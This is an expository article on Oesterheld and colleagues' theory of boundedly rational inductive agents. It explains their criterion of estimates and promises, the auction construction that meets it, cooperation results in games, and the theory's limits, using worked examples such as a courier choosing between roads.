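Decisions are harder to test than beliefs. In a later interview with Filan, Oesterheld explained that he can check someone's predictions without acting on them, but if he ignores someone's advice to exercise more, he never finds out whether the advice was good.

### Recommendations and promises

In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. Before receiving each reward rₜ, the agent gives an estimate eₜ of it. For each round, a hypothesis likewise gives an option, called its recommendation, and a number hₜ, called its promise.

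The first condition on the agent is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. For every ε above zero, the average

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

must eventually stay below ε.

The second condition concerns promises that exceed the agent's estimate. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in every round where hₜ is greater than eₜ. If it does so infinitely often, there must be a set M of test rounds, in which the agent took the recommended action, such that the hypothesis's record

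Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the rounds in M up to T,

goes to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds of rejection. Oesterheld and his co-authors call an agent that meets both conditions, for every hypothesis in a given class, a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting anything by always estimating 1. An agent that meets both must have estimates at least as high as any promise that holds reliably, and an average reward at least as high as its estimates.

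An agent that only compared the average rewards of different strategies could rank them wrongly if it tested them on different days. Suppose the options give rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 on poor days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on good days. If the agent tests "take the best option" on poor days and "take the worst option" on good days, the first strategy averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The agent can avoid this error by comparing each hypothesis's rewards with what it promised. A hypothesis that recommends the best option and promises 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on good days promises the correct reward on every test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

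### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account of play money and bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances must sum to infinity over time, but the average total allowance across hypotheses per round must go to zero.

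Suppose the courier's reward is always 0.7 on the river road and 0.5 on the hill road. One hypothesis recommends the hill road and promises 1, and the other recommends the river road and promises 0.7. Both accounts start at 1, and each receives 0.1/t after morning t.

| Morning | Hill bid | River bid | Road taken | Reward | Hill account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 | hill | 0.5 | 0.600 |
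| 2 | 0.600 | 0.700 | river | 0.7 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.700 | river | 0.7 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.700 | river | 0.7 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.708 | 0.700 | hill | 0.5 | 0.520 |

The hill hypothesis next wins on morning 34, then on morning 249, then around morning 1,840. In 10,000 mornings, the courier takes the hill road only five times, which reduces his total reward by 1. The tests never stop, so the record of the hill hypothesis goes to minus infinity, as the second condition requires. His estimate never falls below 0.7, so he never rejects the river hypothesis.

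The auction meets the first condition because every overestimate is deducted from the winner's account. An account can't fall below zero, since a bid can't exceed the account's balance and rewards are never negative. The agent's total overestimation is therefore at most the total money it has handed out, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

It meets the second condition because the agent can reject a hypothesis only when its account is smaller than its promise. If this keeps happening even though the hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount in its tests, which are the rounds it won.

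The auction needs little computing time beyond what the hypotheses require. If the class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute in time proportional to t² in round t, the agent needs only slightly more time than that. Oesterheld told Filan that the known algorithm for logical induction is much slower because it has to search for prices that are consistent with the trades those prices cause, while the auction only has to find the highest bid.

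A BRIA can't belong to its own hypothesis class, except in trivial cases. If it did, another hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But the theorems about BRIAs don't require the agent to be in the class, so two BRIAs can play each other without a reflective oracle.

### What the agent is sure to earn

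Suppose that in each round, taking some option gives a reward of at least Lₜ, and that a hypothesis in the class can identify the option and compute Lₜ. If a hypothesis recommends this option and promises Lₜ, the reward is never less than promised, so the hypothesis's record is never negative and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least Lₜ. Since the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards, its average reward in the long run is at least the average of Lₜ.

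The theory needs a substitute for realizability here. No hypothesis has to be true of the whole environment, but the guarantee is no stronger than the reliable promises in the class. A hypothesis that always promises 0 is perfectly reliable but useless, as is the partial hypothesis that anything can happen.

Hypotheses can specialise by promising a reward only in some situations. Suppose the hill road yields 0.95 on Sundays. A hypothesis can recommend that road and promise 0.95 on Sundays, then promise 0 on other days, which amounts to no claim about them. Together with the river hypothesis, it guarantees the courier a long-run average of about 0.736 a day. Oesterheld contrasts this with regret minimisation, where a learner generally only learns which single expert is best.

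The guarantee extends to random rewards. If one option in each decision is a lottery whose expected value the hypotheses can compute, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those expected values. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the expected value. By the law of large numbers, their records eventually stay positive, so the agent can't keep rejecting them.

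Oesterheld and colleagues wanted the same result for rewards that are fixed but too hard to compute. In their example, one option in round t pays the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ, and the other pays a known amount xₜ. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical fact, so it offers no guidance beyond calculating the digit. Suppose that no method within the agent's computing limits can pick out positions where the digits average more or less than 1/2, which appears to be true but has not been proved. A BRIA then learns to bet on the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and to take xₜ when it is above, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. If xₜ alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the BRIA's average reward approaches 0.55.

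### Cooperation through unfavourable tests

In a game between two BRIAs, each player's reward depends on the other's choice. A player's *maximin* payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single action, whatever the other player does. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3/4 for mutual cooperation and 1/4 for mutual defection, the maximin payoff is 1/4, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

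If both players' hypothesis classes contain the simplest fixed hypotheses, each player averages at least its maximin payoff in the long run. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs comes as close to it as we like. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*. Two BRIAs can therefore cooperate almost all the time, even though each aims only at the current round's reward.

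The proof arranges the tests to make defection look bad. In a small share of rounds, Ana defects to test hypotheses that recommend it, and Ben defects too. She receives 1/4 when the hypothesis promised 1, so she has grounds to reject it. In the other rounds, Ben cooperates, and defecting would have given her 1. The criterion allows this because it requires infinitely many tests but doesn't require them to be representative.

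The same freedom can produce a poor result in matching pennies. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, no single action guarantees either player a win, so both maximin payoffs are 0. The theorem therefore allows a pair of BRIAs for which Ana wins about 99 rounds in 100 forever. Ben could win half the rounds on average by flipping a coin that Ana can't predict, and exponential weights would bring him close to that.

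The theorem shows only that cooperating pairs exist. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because whenever it defects, the copy does too. The argument can fail if choices under the two agents' hypotheses depend on unrelated details, such as the colour of a pixel on a wall. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was still unsure whether cooperation can arise without someone tuning the two auctions to match.

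### A reward that regret would give up

Oesterheld and his co-authors chose promises over regret partly because of environments that predict the agent. In their two-box variant of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes the first box with probability p, that box contains 1/4 + p/2 and the second contains p/4 more than the first.

Always taking the first box earns 3/4 a round. The second box then contains 1, so external regret is 1/4 a round. Always taking the second box earns only 1/4, but both boxes then contain the same amount, so regret is zero. A learner that minimises external regret must therefore learn to earn less. A BRIA that chooses without randomising learns to take the first box, because it finds the hypothesis "take the first box and expect 3/4" reliable.

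An agent may also be unable to achieve low regret. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A BRIA learns to choose the first option. Each time it does, the other option appears to offer 1, so its regret is 1/2. An agent can reduce this regret only by randomising in a way the environment can't predict. The paper accepts that artificial agents can nearly always do this, but holds that a definition of rationality shouldn't depend on it.

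### How long a good hypothesis waits

The theorems describe the limit and give no rate at which the agent's rewards improve. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed depends mainly on how soon a good hypothesis receives enough money and how much the agent spends on testing bad ones.

The allowance controls both how much the agent can overestimate and how soon a hypothesis can be tested. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, give hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(ni²) in round n. If all accounts start at zero, total overestimation is at most about 16 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round. But suppose the tenth hypothesis would reliably deliver 0.5, while an earlier one reliably delivers 0.3 and bids that amount every round. The tenth can't win until its account exceeds 0.3, which takes about 6 trillion rounds from its allowance alone.

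An allowance of 1/(i²√n) also satisfies the conditions and cuts the wait to about 250 rounds. The limit on overestimation over 10,000 rounds then rises to about 327, or 0.033 per round. Even then, the wait for the hundredth hypothesis would be more than two million rounds. A hypothesis's place on the list matters much as its prior weight does for a Bayesian.

A BRIA's choices also converge only in frequency. If it has to name the most it would pay for a ticket worth £1 if a coin lands heads, it learns to say 50 pence in almost every round, but it must keep testing hypotheses that recommend £1. A logical inductor's probabilities can converge because a trader with little money barely moves the price. A BRIA can't give a doubtful hypothesis a similarly small influence on a decision, because it has to follow a recommendation completely or not at all.

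According to the paper, no theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing time on any given problem, or at what odds it should bet today on an unproved conjecture. The paper's criterion requires only that the agent learn in the limit. The paper leaves open whether a stronger criterion could give the agent's estimates the kind of consistency that logical inductors have, and whether the theory can help people build better practical systems.

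### Tests that do lasting harm

Endless testing is tolerable only because rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the courier's run, each trip by the hill road reduced his reward by 0.2. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that if a hypothesis is a complete disaster, the agent will still occasionally make the disastrous decision.

The criterion doesn't protect the agent from traps either. At the courier's bad depot, every option gives a reward of 0. He can estimate 0 from then on and test every hypothesis that promises more. Each one will fail, so he will satisfy both conditions for ever while earning nothing.

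Delayed consequences cause losses even when every mistake is reversible, because the theory scores each decision only by its immediate reward. Suppose Ana is a BRIA playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against Ben, who plays tit-for-tat, and her hypotheses can take the previous round into account. One hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1 if she cooperated in the previous round and 1/4 if she didn't. Ben copies her previous move, so defecting always earns the promised reward, and her estimates must eventually be at least as high as those promises.

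But when she cooperates, she gets 1/4 less than the promise, either 3/4 instead of 1 or 0 instead of 1/4. If she cooperated in a tenth of rounds, her estimates would exceed her rewards by at least 0.025 on average, which would violate the first condition. The share of rounds in which she cooperates therefore goes to zero, and her average reward approaches 1/4. She could have averaged 3/4 by always cooperating, and policy regret would include the difference.

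If the environment restarts regularly, the agent can avoid this by treating a policy for a whole episode as one decision. For an environment that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested having hypotheses promise the discounted total of future rewards and receive it gradually as the rewards arrive. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. The main complication is that tests interrupt long plans. If other hypotheses take over in 1 per cent of rounds at random, a plan that needs 100 consecutive actions succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time, and a hypothesis that recommends it has to lower its promise to reflect this.
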